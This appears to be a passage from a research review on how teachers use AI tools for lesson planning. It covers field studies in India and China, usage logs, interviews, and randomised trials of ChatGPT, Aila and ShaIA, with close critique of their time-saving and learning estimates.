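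The tool retrieves material from the textbooks for English, mathematics, science and social science in grades 5 to 10, which its developers scanned and indexed by chapter. GPT-4o then writes a plan in the five stages that the state education department requires: engage, explore, explain, elaborate and evaluate.

Twenty-three curators checked the plans before teachers received them. Some were experienced teachers and others were student teachers, and all had a degree in the subject. They first corrected the learning objectives, which were often too superficial. For a lesson on the reflection of light, the model listed basic definitions but left out image formation and the types of mirror. The model then drafted the full plan from the corrected objectives, and the curator reviewed it block by block. A second model translated the finished plan into Kannada, and a Kannada-medium curator reviewed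 the translation. Teachers could then make their own copies and edit them by hand. A group of 146 keener users could also have AI revise a plan or ask a chatbot about it.

Dennison and colleagues analysed the logs, interviewed 17 curators, 22 teachers and the four mentors who had trained the teachers, and matched 406 teachers' survey answers from before the trial with their answers from after it. The table's figures for copies per curated plan are calculated from the counts Dennison and colleagues reported.

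| | English plans | Kannada plans |
|---|---|---|
| Curated plans in the logs | 965 | 26 |
| Blocks that curators changed | 4.1% | 94.4% |
| Copies that teachers made | 4,064 | 1,480 |
| Copies per curated plan | 4 | 57 |
| Copies that teachers edited | 1.6% | 1.3% |
| Plans that teachers rated "very good" | 87% | 81% |

Most changes to the English plans were cosmetic. Only 29 per cent of the edits concerned content, so curators made substantive corrections in about 92 of 7,744 blocks, or 1.2 per cent. Many of these corrections were to wrong answer options in multiple-choice questions. Audits of lessons generated from bare prompts found far more to criticise, but here the model had the textbook and objectives that a person had already improved. The count also depends on the curator, because only one reviewed each plan and the share of blocks they changed ranged from none to almost 17 per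 cent. This share varied much more between curators than between subjects.

In the Kannada plans, the teaching structure was mostly sound, but the translation was too literal. The model used a word for "uniformity" where the lesson needed "symmetry", and a word for "spectacles" where it needed "mirrors". Curators also replaced understandable phrases that differed from the textbook's, such as "freedom fight" for "freedom struggle". In mathematics, which has many technical terms, they changed 99 per cent of the blocks. Someone who knew a lot about AI but no Kannada could not have made these corrections. The sample is small, and today's models may translate better than the small model the project used.

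The shortage of Kannada plans created more work for teachers, none of which appears in the logs. When no Kannada version existed, they taught in Kannada from an English plan, presumably translating it as they went.

Teachers edited only 85 of the 5,542 plans they made. Dennison and colleagues argue that teachers did not trust the plans blindly, because those they interviewed described adapting plans in their heads and adding activities from training sessions, colleagues and WhatsApp groups. One English teacher said that a lesson takes 10 to 15 class periods, while the plan teachers submit is one page long. Newer teachers tended to follow the written plans more closely.

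This explanation is plausible, but it rests on 22 interviews. Ten of the teachers interviewed were among the keener users, who made up only 14 per cent of all participants. An unedited plan could also mean that the teacher followed it word for word, or filed it and taught something else.

Teachers wrote many of the plans at least partly to meet an administrative requirement. Teachers in Karnataka must submit written lesson plans to the authorities, which typically took them 45 to 90 minutes before the trial. With Shiksha Copilot, most finished in under 15 minutes. Some schools accepted a printout, but others required handwritten plans, so teachers there copied the generated plan by hand. About 61 per cent of users created plans on only one day, preparing the whole ten-week term in one sitting, according to Dennison and colleagues. Plans made that far ahead cannot take account of what a class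 misunderstood the previous week, though this matters less if they are only for submission.

In the final survey, teachers reported using about six of the tool's classroom activities on average, and assessment questions were even more popular. One social science teacher described moving from simply talking to the students to using activities. Teachers liked local examples, such as a science lesson that explained rusting through the salty air of coastal Karnataka, although some examples came from parts of the state that their students did not know. Teachers also missed pictures, for instance in a lesson on parallelograms, and had to search for them online.

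The difficulty levels were a more serious problem. A grade 6 mathematics teacher found that the "beginner" tasks required number skills that the class was still learning. Another mathematics teacher trusted AI on local geography but did not trust it to deliver an effective lesson, because "it doesn't know the background of my students".

In the surveys, teachers reported spending 2.02 fewer hours a week on lesson planning than before. The less active users reported saving 1.5 hours a week, which would be about 18 hours if it held throughout the three months. Yet teachers who used the platform on a single day made an average of 2.6 plans. Even if each plan saved the full 90 minutes, that comes to

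2.6 × 1.5 = 3.9 hours.

Less time spent searching for activities may explain part of the difference, as may the time of year or a wish to please the mentors who sent out the survey. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot separate these explanations. It also did not measure students' learning or teachers' AI literacy, so it cannot show whether teachers who understood AI better adapted the plans better.

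### AdaPT: adapting an existing lesson plan

Teachers often begin with a plan that already works somewhere else. *AdaPT* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for this situation in China, where some teachers from Shanghai spend time in schools in the poorer province of Yunnan.

In a preparatory study, six teachers and two education experts tried a prototype that generated plans from scratch. The teachers used it to redesign a lesson from their own school for a local school with much weaker students. They disliked the prototype because they normally modify plans instead of writing new ones. In interviews they and the experts described five difficulties:

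- **Little systematic information about students.** One teacher pointed out that chemistry starts in grade 8, so there are no earlier marks to look at.
- **Turning differences between classes into specific changes.** A teacher who had moved to a lower-performing school set her usual homework, and most of the class handed it in blank. It took her weeks to realise that small changes would not be enough.
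- **Plans without a common structure.** These are frequent in under-resourced schools and hard for another teacher to rework.
- **Tasks that suit the students' surroundings and interests.** Finding out what those interests are takes time. One of the experts had rebuilt some tasks around *Kung Fu Panda*.
- **Revision spread over several tools.** One teacher drafted a plan with one AI tool and rewrote it with another.

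AdaPT addresses these difficulties in five steps:

1. The teacher uploads a plan. A language model splits it into standards, objectives, information about the students and tasks, and retrieves the matching statements from a stored map of the national curriculum.
2. The teacher describes the new class in ordinary language. The model turns the description into a profile of the students' prior knowledge, interests and ways of working, and of local conditions such as the available computers.
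3. The teacher corrects the profile with sliders, menus and text boxes.
4. The model revises the objectives, decides on an overall approach and then changes the tasks one at a time. It might replace an example about city transport with one about farming.
5. The teacher compares the old and new versions, reads the reason for each change, and edits the result or asks for another version before exporting it.

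Nine teachers and three specialists tested AdaPT in sessions of about an hour. Each used AdaPT and ChatGPT in turn to adapt an information technology lesson for a weaker class like ones they had taught before. They then rated AdaPT on a seven-point scale, on which the researchers treated 4 as equal to ChatGPT. Every average was above 4, and the highest was 6.83, for the completeness of the plans. AdaPT averaged 5.67 for task difficulty and 5.33 for the balance of basic and advanced tasks.

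These ratings are weak evidence that the adapted lessons were better. The participants knew which system the researchers had built, and no students from the weaker classes took part. Some teachers thought AdaPT handled objectives and tasks only slightly better than ChatGPT. The system might correctly explain that a task should be easier because students were poor at debugging, then write one that was still too hard. In a later pilot, two teachers adapted plans for a partner school in 15 to 20 minutes, while others usually needed more than an hour. But these were different people, and the study does not compare the quality of their plans.

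How the teachers used ChatGPT is perhaps more informative than the ratings. They often forgot to describe the class and typed something like "please make the task easier or harder". All of them had used language models for lesson plans before. They had 13 years of teaching experience on average, so they presumably knew a good deal about weaker classes that they left out of the prompt. AdaPT made them supply this information by putting the class profile before the revision.

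### What usage logs record

Esbenshade, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in K-12 Classrooms*, analysed how 2,891 teachers in 12 school districts in Washington State used an assistant called Colleague AI between September and December 2025. Several of the researchers work for the company that makes it. The teachers averaged 12 sessions of about 18 minutes each, and exchanged 412,304 messages with the tool:

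412,304 / (2,891 × 12) ≈ 12 messages per session.

If half of these messages were the tool's replies, teachers sent about six in a typical session, compared with the single request given to each chatbot in the Massachusetts civics audit. But use varied widely. Of the roughly 500 teachers whom the researchers could link to their students, about half had used the tool no more than four times, and a fifth had used it at least 21 times. Frequent users were more likely to follow up on an answer. They may have learned to do so with practice, or teachers who follow up may get better results and so keep using the tool.

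Teachers with more English learners or more students in special education described their students more often and asked for more differentiation. Differentiation came up even more often in the tool's replies than in the teachers' messages. *How K-12 Educators Use AI* (2025) describes a similar pattern, in which AI added sound teaching practices to its answers when the prompt lacked detail. Such additions could remind a teacher to plan for students who need support. If the prompt doesn't mention those students, however, the tool's suggestions are only guesses about what kind of support they need.

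Esbenshade and colleagues also compared the test scores of 12,005 students. Three hours of use by their teachers was associated with reading scores 0.025 standard deviations higher, with no clear difference in mathematics. Because teachers chose whether to use the tool, even this very small difference may reflect which teachers used it rather than any effect of the tool.

Logs rarely contain the reason for a request. *Should There be a Teacher In-the-Loop?* (2026) recorded teachers on video while they used ChatGPT to personalise 143 middle-school mathematics problems, and asked them to explain what they were doing. A teacher might say that her students struggle with fractions and then ask ChatGPT to change the numbers. The log would contain only the request, so someone reading it without the video could think the edit was trivial and miss that it depended on knowing the class.

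Teachers also write prompts for chatbots that their students will use, which lets researchers compare what a teacher intended with what happened. *Teacher-Authored Prompts for Configuring Student-AI Dialogue* (2026) covers 1,479 conversations in 39 classrooms in spring 2025. Almost all the conversations stayed on topic, but 38 per cent were less demanding than the teacher had planned, as measured on the Depth of Knowledge scale. When teachers aimed for level 3, which calls for strategic thinking, nearly half of the conversations fell short. The shortfall was 0.22 levels smaller when the prompt stated exactly what students had to do to finish. When the prompt told the chatbot not to give direct answers, the rate at which it gave the final answer was 8.5 percentage points lower. Clear wording seems to help modestly, though some of the difference may arise because teachers who write clear prompts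 also prepare their classes better.

### The transition phase and other interview studies

Liu, Wang and Xia (2025), in *Enhancing the Transition Phase in Lesson Planning Using AI Systems*, describe how Chinese teachers adjust when they start planning lessons with AI. They recruited 51 teachers and interviewed eight in depth. Teachers first learn to operate the system, usually quickly. They then work out how to apply it in their teaching, which takes longer and varies more from person to person. One teacher knew the available features but had trouble building them into lessons. Another could find resources but was unsure whether a particular one would achieve the lesson's objective. Eventually teachers settle into a routine, which Liu and colleagues call the adaptation phase.

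The hesitation over resources resembles the judgement a teacher makes about a generated worksheet. Much of the study is less relevant, because the systems included tablets and electronic whiteboards, and some early problems involved an unresponsive stylus. Only three teachers were interviewed twice, so the account of how teachers change relies heavily on what teachers remembered.

Liu and colleagues also sort teachers into pioneers, followers, conservatives and disengagers, though eight teachers is a small sample for four types. They class a physics teacher with 38 years of experience as a conservative because he used the system mainly to find resources. He thought its interactive features did not suit high-school students. The interviews cannot establish whether he was resisting change or was right about his students.

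Beginning teachers have less experience to guide such a decision. Smith-Mutegi, Miles and Mohorn-Mintah (2026), in *The Perceptions of GenAI Tools in Lesson Planning*, followed nine of them, seven in science and two in mathematics, through a university course in the southeastern United States. The instructor, also the lead researcher, taught them to state in a prompt who they were, what they wanted, which standard it should meet and why they needed it. The teachers answered a questionnaire after each of three lesson plans.

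Some teachers used AI for assessments and rubrics, and others mainly to get started. One disliked the suggestions but found that they led to better ideas. Teachers who didn't use AI often had a good alternative, such as school district materials, a mentor's worksheets or a plan they had taught before. When the researchers asked about challenges, five of the nine chose lack of trust or reliability, and only two chose alignment with the curriculum or with their way of teaching. Audits suggest that poor alignment is common, so some of these teachers may have missed it. They may also have rejected the material for other reasons before checking alignment. The researchers did not score the generated plans, and the data date from autumn 2023, when ChatGPT was less than a year old.

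*What Teachers Want From Generative AI Professional Learning* (Nucci, 2026) summarises interviews from 2025 and 2026 in which more than 60 American educators described how they learn to work with AI-generated materials. It was published by WestEd, a non-profit research organisation that also offers training on AI. The teachers said they gained confidence by getting a poor answer, revising the prompt and trying again, rather than by watching a demonstration. They wanted protected time to do this with their own lessons, alongside colleagues who teach the same subject. A mathematics teacher can then ask a colleague whether a generated explanation is wrong or merely unfamiliar. The brief does not include the number of teachers who held each view.

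Some problems with AI-generated materials remain no matter how often a teacher revises the prompt. For *How K-12 Teachers Adapt Generative AI to Local Classroom Demands*, Xiao, Xiao and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten teachers each in South Africa, Taiwan and the United States, and grouped their tasks by the effort needed to get a usable result. Letters to parents and ideas for activities needed only small edits. Fixing test questions at the wrong level took repeated prompting, and improving vague material on local culture took the teacher's own knowledge. In the hardest cases, the tool did not support a local language, local knowledge did not exist in digital form, or the tool's filters blocked the topic. All 30 teachers used AI frequently, so the study probably understates how hard the middle group of tasks is for beginners.

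### A fall from 10 hours to 4.75

*Embedding AI in Lesson Planning* (Carson, Benfield and Anderson, 2026) reports one of the largest time savings. Fifteen teachers in five English primary schools used ChatGPT and several education tools over two school terms. Their average planning time fell by 52.5 per cent, from 10 hours a week to 4.75.

This is a before-and-after study without a comparison group, and the teachers estimated their own hours. What it measured can be written as

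change in reported hours = effect of AI + other changes over the two terms + changes in how teachers estimate their time.

The study cannot separate these three parts. If similar teachers without the tools had gone from 10 hours to 8 over the same period, for example because they had finished planning a new unit, the effect of AI would be a saving of 3.25 hours instead of 5.25. The teachers also received workshops, drop-in sessions and a shared collection of prompts, which may also have saved time. Two of the three researchers work for the trust that runs the schools, so teachers may have felt some pressure to report good results.

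Some of the other figures are inconsistent. According to the paper, all 15 teachers completed both surveys, and the share who felt confident about planning rose from 50 to 100 per cent, but half of 15 is not a whole number. The reported starting share who felt able to meet the needs of their class, 37.5 per cent, is also impossible with 15 people.

The teachers' journals are more useful for understanding how they worked with the materials. Teachers wrote that AI saved them from starting from scratch and gave them a structure, which they then adapted. One subject leader said that AI "doesn't know my class" and that its value lay in how teachers shaped the result. Several teachers also found that other duties, such as data entry, took up the time they had saved. Spending less time on planning therefore does not necessarily give teachers more time to adapt lessons.

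### Difficulties sorted by cause

Teachers in these studies struggled for several different reasons, and better knowledge of AI would help with only some of them.

| Cause | Example from the field studies | Could AI literacy remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Vague prompts | A request for an "easier" task with no description of the class | Largely |
| Failure to notice errors | Wrong options in multiple-choice questions, which curators had to correct | Partly |
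| Weak subject knowledge | Objectives on reflection that leave out image formation | No |
| Missing information about the class | "Beginner" tasks that assume number skills the class lacks | Only if the teacher has the information |
| Lack of time | Three teachers for seven classes in one Karnataka school | No, though it can speed up some tasks |
| Unusable formats | Plans that teachers move between several tools or copy by hand | Sometimes |
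| Limits of the tool | Unsupported languages and blocked topics | No |

Vague prompts are the easiest to improve. An educator quoted in American Institutes for Research's *Teaching With AI* (2026) asks for a Spanish reading text at level A2 (elementary on a common European scale), with a particular list of vocabulary and questions. A colleague could learn to write such a request in an afternoon. Good software can also make up for missing skill, as AdaPT did by requesting a description of the class. Even with a precise prompt, though, the model may get a task's difficulty wrong.

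The evidence on unnoticed errors is thin. None of these studies gave teachers a plan with known faults and counted how many they missed. AI literacy can help a teacher know where to look, but recognising an error still takes subject knowledge, especially when the error is an omission. Even if every sentence in the objectives on the reflection of light were correct, something could be missing, and a teacher who is unsure about optics would have no reason to suspect it. One curator thought that an ordinary teacher could spot the small faults in a finished plan, but that setting the learning objectives required an expert.

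The remedy for missing information depends on whether anyone has it. The teachers who asked ChatGPT for an easier task could have described a weaker class, and training could teach them to do that. A teacher who is new to a school, or whose students have never taken the subject, may not know enough about the class to describe it. A short diagnostic quiz would then be more useful than a better prompt. AI can draft the quiz, but the teacher still has to give it to the class and read the answers.

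Formats have received the least attention. The Chinese teachers complained about moving between platforms, but none of the studies measured how much time teachers lose when a tool cannot export to the slides, documents or learning platform their school uses. Teachers who know the tools well may find workarounds, such as asking for a table that pastes cleanly into a document. Such workarounds would not help the teachers in Karnataka whose schools insisted on handwritten plans. Teachers there liked the tool mainly because its plans already followed the format the authorities required.

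Schools and ministries can also have other people do some of the work. In Karnataka, 23 curators checked plans for more than a thousand teachers, who had only three hours of training on the tool. This makes sense for faults that are the same in every classroom, such as a wrong Kannada word for symmetry, which a curator can correct once for the whole state. But only the grade 6 teacher can tell that the class is not ready for the "beginner" exercises.

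## Randomised trials of AI in lesson planning

Fifteen teachers in five English primary schools reported that AI had halved their planning time, but there was no way to tell how much of the fall would have happened without it. A randomised trial addresses this by assigning teachers or schools to groups at random. With enough teachers or schools, the groups should start out with similar experience, workloads and enthusiasm for technology, so a later difference in planning time is probably due to what the researchers asked one group to do.

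Two randomised trials of AI in lesson planning have finished in England. The National Foundation for Educational Research (NFER) ran both for the Education Endowment Foundation (EEF), a charity that funds research in schools. *ChatGPT in lesson preparation* (Roy, Poet and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of ChatGPT with science teachers, who also received an online guide to using it. The other trial tested Aila, a free lesson-planning tool from Oak National Academy, a government-backed provider of teaching resources. The EEF published the results of the Aila trial in October 2026 in *AI tool reduced primary teachers' lesson planning time by a quarter*.

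| | ChatGPT trial | Aila trial |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Ten weeks, summer term 2024 | Ten weeks, autumn term 2025 |
| Participants | 259 teachers in 68 schools | 464 teachers in 108 schools |
| Students' ages | 11 to 13 | 7 to 11 |
| Planning covered | Science | All subjects |
| Comparison group | No generative AI | Any AI tool except Aila |
| Weekly planning time, comparison group | 81.5 minutes | 3 hours 19 minutes |
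| Weekly planning time, group with the tool | 56.2 minutes | 2 hours 30 minutes |
| Saving | 25.3 minutes (31%) | 49 minutes (24%) |
| Quality of resources | No evidence of a difference | No worse |
| Extent of use | Usually one or two activities in a lesson | About 7% of lessons |

The EEF's project page, *Does using Aila, an AI lesson-planning assistant, reduce the time teachers spend …*, lists 86 schools instead of 108, probably because it still shows the recruitment target. According to the EEF's launch announcement, *New trial will find out if Oak's AI-powered lesson planning tool can reduce workload*, NFER aimed to recruit 86 schools and about 450 teachers. The better figure for the schools that took part is therefore 108.

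In both trials, teachers used the tool less as the weeks went by. Teachers in the ChatGPT trial mostly used it to write questions and quizzes or to find ideas for activities. They typically spent the time they saved on other planning and teaching tasks, or worked less. In the Aila group, 81 per cent of teachers used the tool at least once, but fewer than one in five felt it had meaningfully changed their teaching or planning.

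### How Aila drafts a lesson

A teacher starts by choosing a year group, a subject and a topic. Aila suggests a learning objective based on England's national curriculum, followed by activities for the lesson. The teacher can then refine the plan in a chat with Aila or download it and edit it by hand.

According to Oak National Academy's official description, *Aila (Oak's AI Lesson Assistant)*, Aila's chat runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The tool draws on similar lessons retrieved from Oak's own bank, which it also shows to the teacher, and a separate language model checks the output. Oak's *AI experiments* adds that teachers can have Aila make glossaries, tasks and quizzes for a lesson they have already planned, and adjust them to suit their pupils.

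This design should prevent some of the faults in the Year 3 fractions lesson, such as the unlike denominators, but not those that depend on the school's own sequence or on the class. Many teachers in the trial adapted Aila's output before using it in class, as Oak intended.

Retrieval can also make teachers trust a tool more. One experienced secondary teacher told Oak National Academy that they had faith in Aila because it draws on Oak's existing materials. This is a better reason to trust that a lesson matches the wording of the curriculum than that it suits the level of a particular class.

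Oak National Academy is working on the problem of sequence. In a June 2026 article listed on Oak's *AI in education* page, its interim chief executive, John Roberts, discusses how "knowledge graphs" of school subjects could improve generated lessons. A knowledge graph maps the connections between ideas. It could record, for example, that adding 1/2 and 1/4 depends on equivalent fractions.

### How NFER measured time and quality

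Teachers recorded their planning time in a weekly diary. This is more reliable than estimating a typical week at the end of term, because they only have to remember a few days. However, the times are still self-reported, and the teachers knew which group they were in.

In the ChatGPT trial, the main result covers only weeks six to ten. The researchers treated the first five weeks as a learning period because learning to use ChatGPT might at first add to teachers' workload, according to the study plan by Roy, Aston and colleagues, which has the same title as the results. Before the trial, they also asked teachers how long they spent planning in a typical week, to allow for differences between the groups. The Aila trial measured average planning time over the full ten weeks, so its figure includes any time teachers spent getting used to the tool.

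To compare quality, NFER gave samples of lesson resources from both groups to independent reviewers who did not know how teachers had made them. In the plan for the ChatGPT trial, a panel of teachers would rank the resources. Most audits lack such a comparison with ordinary lessons. The reviewers also saw finished resources, which matter more to students than drafts.

However, the ChatGPT trial could have missed a real difference in quality. Schools Week's *Can ChatGPT help tackle teacher workload* cautions that the trial's finding of no difference came from a limited sample. If reviewers with no real preference compared 100 pairs of resources, they would still choose the AI group's version anywhere from about 40 to 60 times by chance, so a modest difference could easily go unnoticed.

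The Aila result has a further weakness, because teachers planned so few lessons with the tool. If NFER sampled resources from all of the group's lessons,

difference between groups = 0.07 × difference between lessons planned with and without Aila.

Even if the lessons planned with Aila were half a standard deviation worse, the group's average would be only 0.035 standard deviations lower, which is too small a difference for any panel of reviewers to detect. The quality result is much stronger if NFER deliberately sampled lessons that teachers had planned with Aila.

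Neither trial measured how well teachers adapted the AI drafts. To measure this, reviewers would have needed to score both the AI draft and the teacher's final version, and to know something about the class. A good final worksheet could come from a good draft the teacher left alone or a poor one the teacher fixed. A teacher could also have made a good draft worse, for example by simplifying a text until it no longer explained the science.

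### What the comparison groups could use

The results do not show that ChatGPT saves more time than Aila, although 31 per cent is more than 24 per cent. The trials measured different things:

ChatGPT trial: saving = time without generative AI − time with ChatGPT

Aila trial: saving = time with any tools except Aila − time with Aila and any other tools.

Roy and colleagues decided that a group without any generative AI would be the most useful comparison while there was so little evidence. They acknowledged that this did not represent normal practice in 2024, when many teachers were already trying AI. By August, 57 per cent of teachers used at least one AI tool for schoolwork, according to a Teacher Tapp poll cited by Poet and Aston in *Teachers' use of ChatGPT in lesson preparation can save time*. Some teachers in the comparison group probably had to give up a tool they liked. If this slowed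 their planning, the trial slightly overstates how much time a teacher who has never used AI would save.

By the autumn of 2025, most teachers in England had used generative AI for their work, so a ban on all AI would have been even less realistic. The Aila trial's comparison group presumably included many AI users, which makes the 24 per cent saving more impressive than the same saving over teachers who used no AI.

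Both groups in the Aila trial also had to avoid looking for new resources on Oak's main website, although they could keep using any they already had, according to NFER's *Lesson planning using AI lesson assistant, Aila*. Teachers in the Aila group could still see Oak lessons through Aila, while the comparison group could not get new ones. This rule kept the comparison clean, but it means the trial cannot show whether planning with Aila is faster than downloading a ready-made Oak lesson and changing it by hand.

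The NFER (2025) trial accepted only teachers who expected to create at least some resources from scratch and who were not already using Aila regularly, so they were not a random sample of the profession. Teachers at a school that buys a complete scheme of lessons for every subject would have less planning time to save.

### A saving of 49 minutes from 7 per cent of lessons

Teachers in the Aila group planned only about 7 per cent of their lessons with the tool but spent about a quarter less time on planning. A primary teacher who teaches five lessons a day has 25 a week. On that assumption,

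25 × 0.07 = 1.75 lessons a week planned with Aila

49 / 1.75 = 28 minutes saved for each of those lessons.

With 20 lessons a week the figure would be 35 minutes, and with 30 it would be 23.

The comparison group spent 199 minutes a week on planning, an average of 8 minutes for each of 25 lessons. Teachers cannot save 28 minutes on a lesson that takes 8 minutes to plan, so if Aila accounts for the whole saving, they must have used it for lessons that would otherwise have taken much longer than average to plan.

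That is possible, because a teacher who already has last year's slides may need only a few minutes to prepare. If the 1.75 lessons would have taken 45 minutes each without Aila, or 79 minutes in total, the other 23 or so lessons would have taken about 5 minutes each. This is consistent with the EEF's explanation for the low use of Aila, which is that the tool is mainly for planning whole lessons from scratch, and teachers did not often need to do that.

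In *Can AI give teachers their Sunday nights back?*, a podcast episode with Roberts, Hills and Henkel (2026) state that the entire saving came from this 7 per cent of lessons. The trial cannot establish this, because it randomised teachers rather than lessons. It compares the two groups' total planning time, and the difference could have come from any part of the week.

Several other explanations, if true, would reduce the saving per lesson. The table shows the effect of each alone, again assuming 25 lessons a week. The error sizes are invented for illustration.

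| Assumption | Saving per lesson planned with Aila |
|---|---|
| All reported figures are accurate | 28 minutes |
| The Aila group understated its planning time by 10% | 18 minutes |
| Teachers recorded only half of the lessons they planned with Aila | 14 minutes |
| The Aila group also used other AI tools for two more lessons a week than the comparison group | 13 minutes |

Together, these three errors would leave a saving of only about 6 minutes per lesson with AI.

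Diary errors matter here only if they differ between the groups. If everyone rounds 50 minutes up to an hour, the comparison is hardly affected. But teachers in the Aila group knew they were testing a tool meant to save time, which could have led some to round down. A teacher might also forget to count a lesson for which Aila provided only a quiz. According to its privacy notice for the trial, NFER had arranged for Oak to share data on how teachers used Aila for individual lessons. NFER could use those records to check whether the diaries missed many lessons, but not to correct the planning times.

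Other tools could plausibly explain part of the 49-minute saving, because many teachers in the trial preferred them to Aila. Being asked to plan with AI may have led some teachers to use ChatGPT more often than they otherwise would have. The saving would still be real, but part of it would come from the encouragement to use AI rather than from Aila's design.

The EEF also found that teachers who used Aila more saved more time, even after excluding the first week and the half-term break. This suggests that the tool itself contributed to the time saved. It is weaker evidence than the comparison between groups, because teachers chose how much to use Aila, and it may have best suited the planning of those who used it often.

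The ChatGPT trial has a similar but smaller discrepancy. Planning time fell by nearly a third, although teachers used ChatGPT for a fairly modest part of their planning. Both trials relied on diaries, so they could share the same error. Most likely, AI saved a good deal of time on a few demanding lessons, and the diaries somewhat exaggerate the total time saved.

### Oak's earlier estimate

Oak's own research before the trial had suggested a much larger saving. When Oak launched Aila in 2024, it announced that around 60 teachers had saved about three and a half hours a week on lesson planning (Booth, *Meet Aila, Oak Academy's new AI assistant*). The trial's comparison group spent only 3 hours and 19 minutes a week on all its planning, so a typical teacher there could not have saved that much even by doing no planning.

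The 60 teachers may have had more planning to do. They were also probably keener on the tool than teachers whom NFER assigned to it by chance. The 49-minute average presumably includes the 19 per cent of the Aila group who never used it. If being in the group made no difference to those teachers, the average saving for the rest was

49 / 0.81 = 60 minutes a week,

which is still far below Oak's figure.

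Much of the gap could come from how often teachers used Aila. At 28 minutes per lesson, a teacher would need to plan seven or eight lessons a week with it to save three and a half hours. One user quoted in Oak's publicity estimated that Aila could save around 30 minutes per lesson, close to the figure implied by the trial. An enthusiast who plans a lesson from scratch every day or two could truthfully report a large saving, but it would be a mistake to multiply that saving by every teacher in the country.

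### Who gained most

Aila most benefited teachers who were new to the profession, lacked confidence in their subject knowledge or teaching methods, or were confident with technology. Tes' *Oak's AI tool cuts planning time but mixed views on effectiveness* reports that newer teachers were also more likely than experienced colleagues to create lesson plans with Aila. Experienced teachers often preferred to modify plans they already had, much like the Chinese teachers who disliked the first version of AdaPT.

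Part of the advantage for new teachers may be that they spend longer planning. A saving of 24 per cent is 72 minutes for someone who plans for five hours a week and 29 minutes for someone who plans for two. Oak National Academy's *Research and insights* reports that, in interviews about Oak's resources in general, early-career teachers, trainees and teachers working outside their specialism also described the biggest improvements in both time and lesson quality. New teachers have not yet built up a collection of lessons to reuse.

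Teachers who are unsure of a subject are the most likely to miss faults in a generated lesson, but an average quality score for the whole Aila group would not show whether they did. To find out, researchers would need to compare resources from less confident teachers separately, preferably in the subjects those teachers found hardest.

The EEF raises a longer-term concern that teachers who hand over all their planning may not develop their own expertise. New teachers learn to see a subject as children do partly by working out which example to use first and which mistake it might cause. A ten-week trial is too short to show whether Aila interferes with this learning. Aila could also help, if new teachers study good plans from Oak and learn to plan from them.

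The Aila trial's best evidence that AI literacy matters is its result for confidence with technology, but this evidence is weak. The Taiwanese test of teachers showed that confidence is a poor guide to knowledge, and confidence with technology is broader than confidence with AI. Teachers who are comfortable with new software may also have found it easier to fit Aila into their week. Roberts explains in Schools Week's *AI needs to fit around how teachers work* (2026) that Oak had put Aila on a separate experimental website, so teachers had to open another tool to use it. Oak now intends to bring AI to the places where teachers already plan lessons. A better model alone would not raise use much if most lessons need only a small change to an existing plan.

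### Student learning and a trial in Bogotá

The English trials did not measure what students learned. The EEF originally wanted the ChatGPT trial to do so, but Roy and colleagues calculated that they would need 156 schools to detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations on a standard science test. Only about a third of such a test would cover topics that the teachers taught during the trial. An effect of 0.2 on those topics would therefore appear as about 0.07 on the whole test. The number of schools needed grows with the inverse square of the effect, so detecting it would take roughly

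156 × (0.2 / 0.07)² ≈ 1,270 schools.

A test limited to the topics taught would need fewer schools, but somebody would have to write it and check that it worked.

Randomised trials of AI for lesson planning are rare outside England. *Complementing Teachers* (Barrera-Osorio and Muñoz-Morales, 2026) describes the most relevant one, an ongoing trial in Colombia of ShaIA, a planning platform for mathematics teachers in grades 6 to 9. The researchers assigned 70 public secondary schools in low-income parts of Bogotá to receive the platform and 88 to a comparison group.

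ShaIA collects information about the class before it drafts a lesson plan. The teacher describes the course, specifies the learning objectives and chooses characteristics that apply to the students, such as recent migration, disability or a first language other than Spanish. The platform then lists 35 factors that may affect how students learn mathematics, and the teacher picks the 10 to 15 that matter most in that class. For each one, ShaIA suggests teaching strategies, such as showing an idea in several ways, and builds the chosen strategies into lesson plans and activities. This process gives the model much more information than a request for an "easier" lesson would. The information still describes the class in general terms, though, and would not include a specific mistake that students made in a recent lesson.

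Students took a mathematics test in August 2025 and another in November, after a few months at most with the platform. The November results come from 2,432 students in only 29 schools. After the researchers left out a school from the comparison group that had received ShaIA after all, students in the ShaIA schools scored about 0.21 standard deviations higher, with adjustments for background and earlier scores. The usual 95 per cent interval is

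0.207 ± 1.96 × 0.098 = 0.01 to 0.40.

A method better suited to a small number of schools gives a p-value of 0.056, just short of the conventional threshold of 0.05.

The abstract gives a range of 0.2 to 0.4, but the upper figure is not credible as a typical effect. It comes from comparisons within the small blocks of similar schools that the researchers had used for randomisation. By November, only four of these blocks had test results from both groups, and the assignment had gone entirely to plan in only one of the four. Barrera-Osorio and Muñoz-Morales treat the larger figures as upper bounds.

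Even 0.2 may be too high. The researchers could not choose the 29 schools at random because they had little time before the school year ended. When they kept only schools from blocks where every school had followed its original assignment, the estimate fell to 0.13, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.37. However, the ShaIA schools had scored slightly lower than the comparison schools in August, and their relative position improved by 0.17 to 0.24 standard deviations in all four analyses that did not compare schools within blocks. The gain was concentrated in probability and statistics and in problem solving, with little change in geometry or reasoning. This uneven pattern could reflect a real effect, but it could also have arisen by chance because the researchers looked at six parts of the test.

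The trial also gave teachers a great deal of support alongside the software. They could attend an opening training session, three workshops and three webinars, and staff visited their schools four times. Support made up about three-quarters of the cost of 1,096 dollars per teacher. About 76 per cent of the teachers used ShaIA at least once, and those who did used it nine times on average. Average attendance at the training was about half. If students did learn more, the cause could be the platform, the training in how to teach mixed classes, or both. Final tests, due by the end of the 2026 school year, should give a better estimate of the combined effect but will not separate the effect of the platform from that of the training.

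Another programme of trials, in Africa and internationally, examines a different use of AI. For example, Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) covers a trial in Sierra Leone in which students used AI themselves during mathematics lessons. A gain in that trial would therefore not show that AI improves lesson plans.

### Trials of guidance

The ChatGPT trial gave teachers the tool and the guide together. The guide covered six uses, including adapting existing materials for a particular group, and warned teachers to check the output for mistakes. No teachers received ChatGPT without the guide, so the trial can't show whether the guide made a difference.

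The EEF's *Does guided use of Microsoft Copilot reduce the time teachers spend …* describes a trial due to start in February 2027 in colleges that teach students aged 16 to 19, in subjects from construction to repeat courses in English and mathematics. It randomises guidance on using Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot, which every participating college must already make available to its teachers. Some subject departments will receive a short digital guide. The others will carry on as usual, with whatever AI tools they like, and get the guide after the trial.

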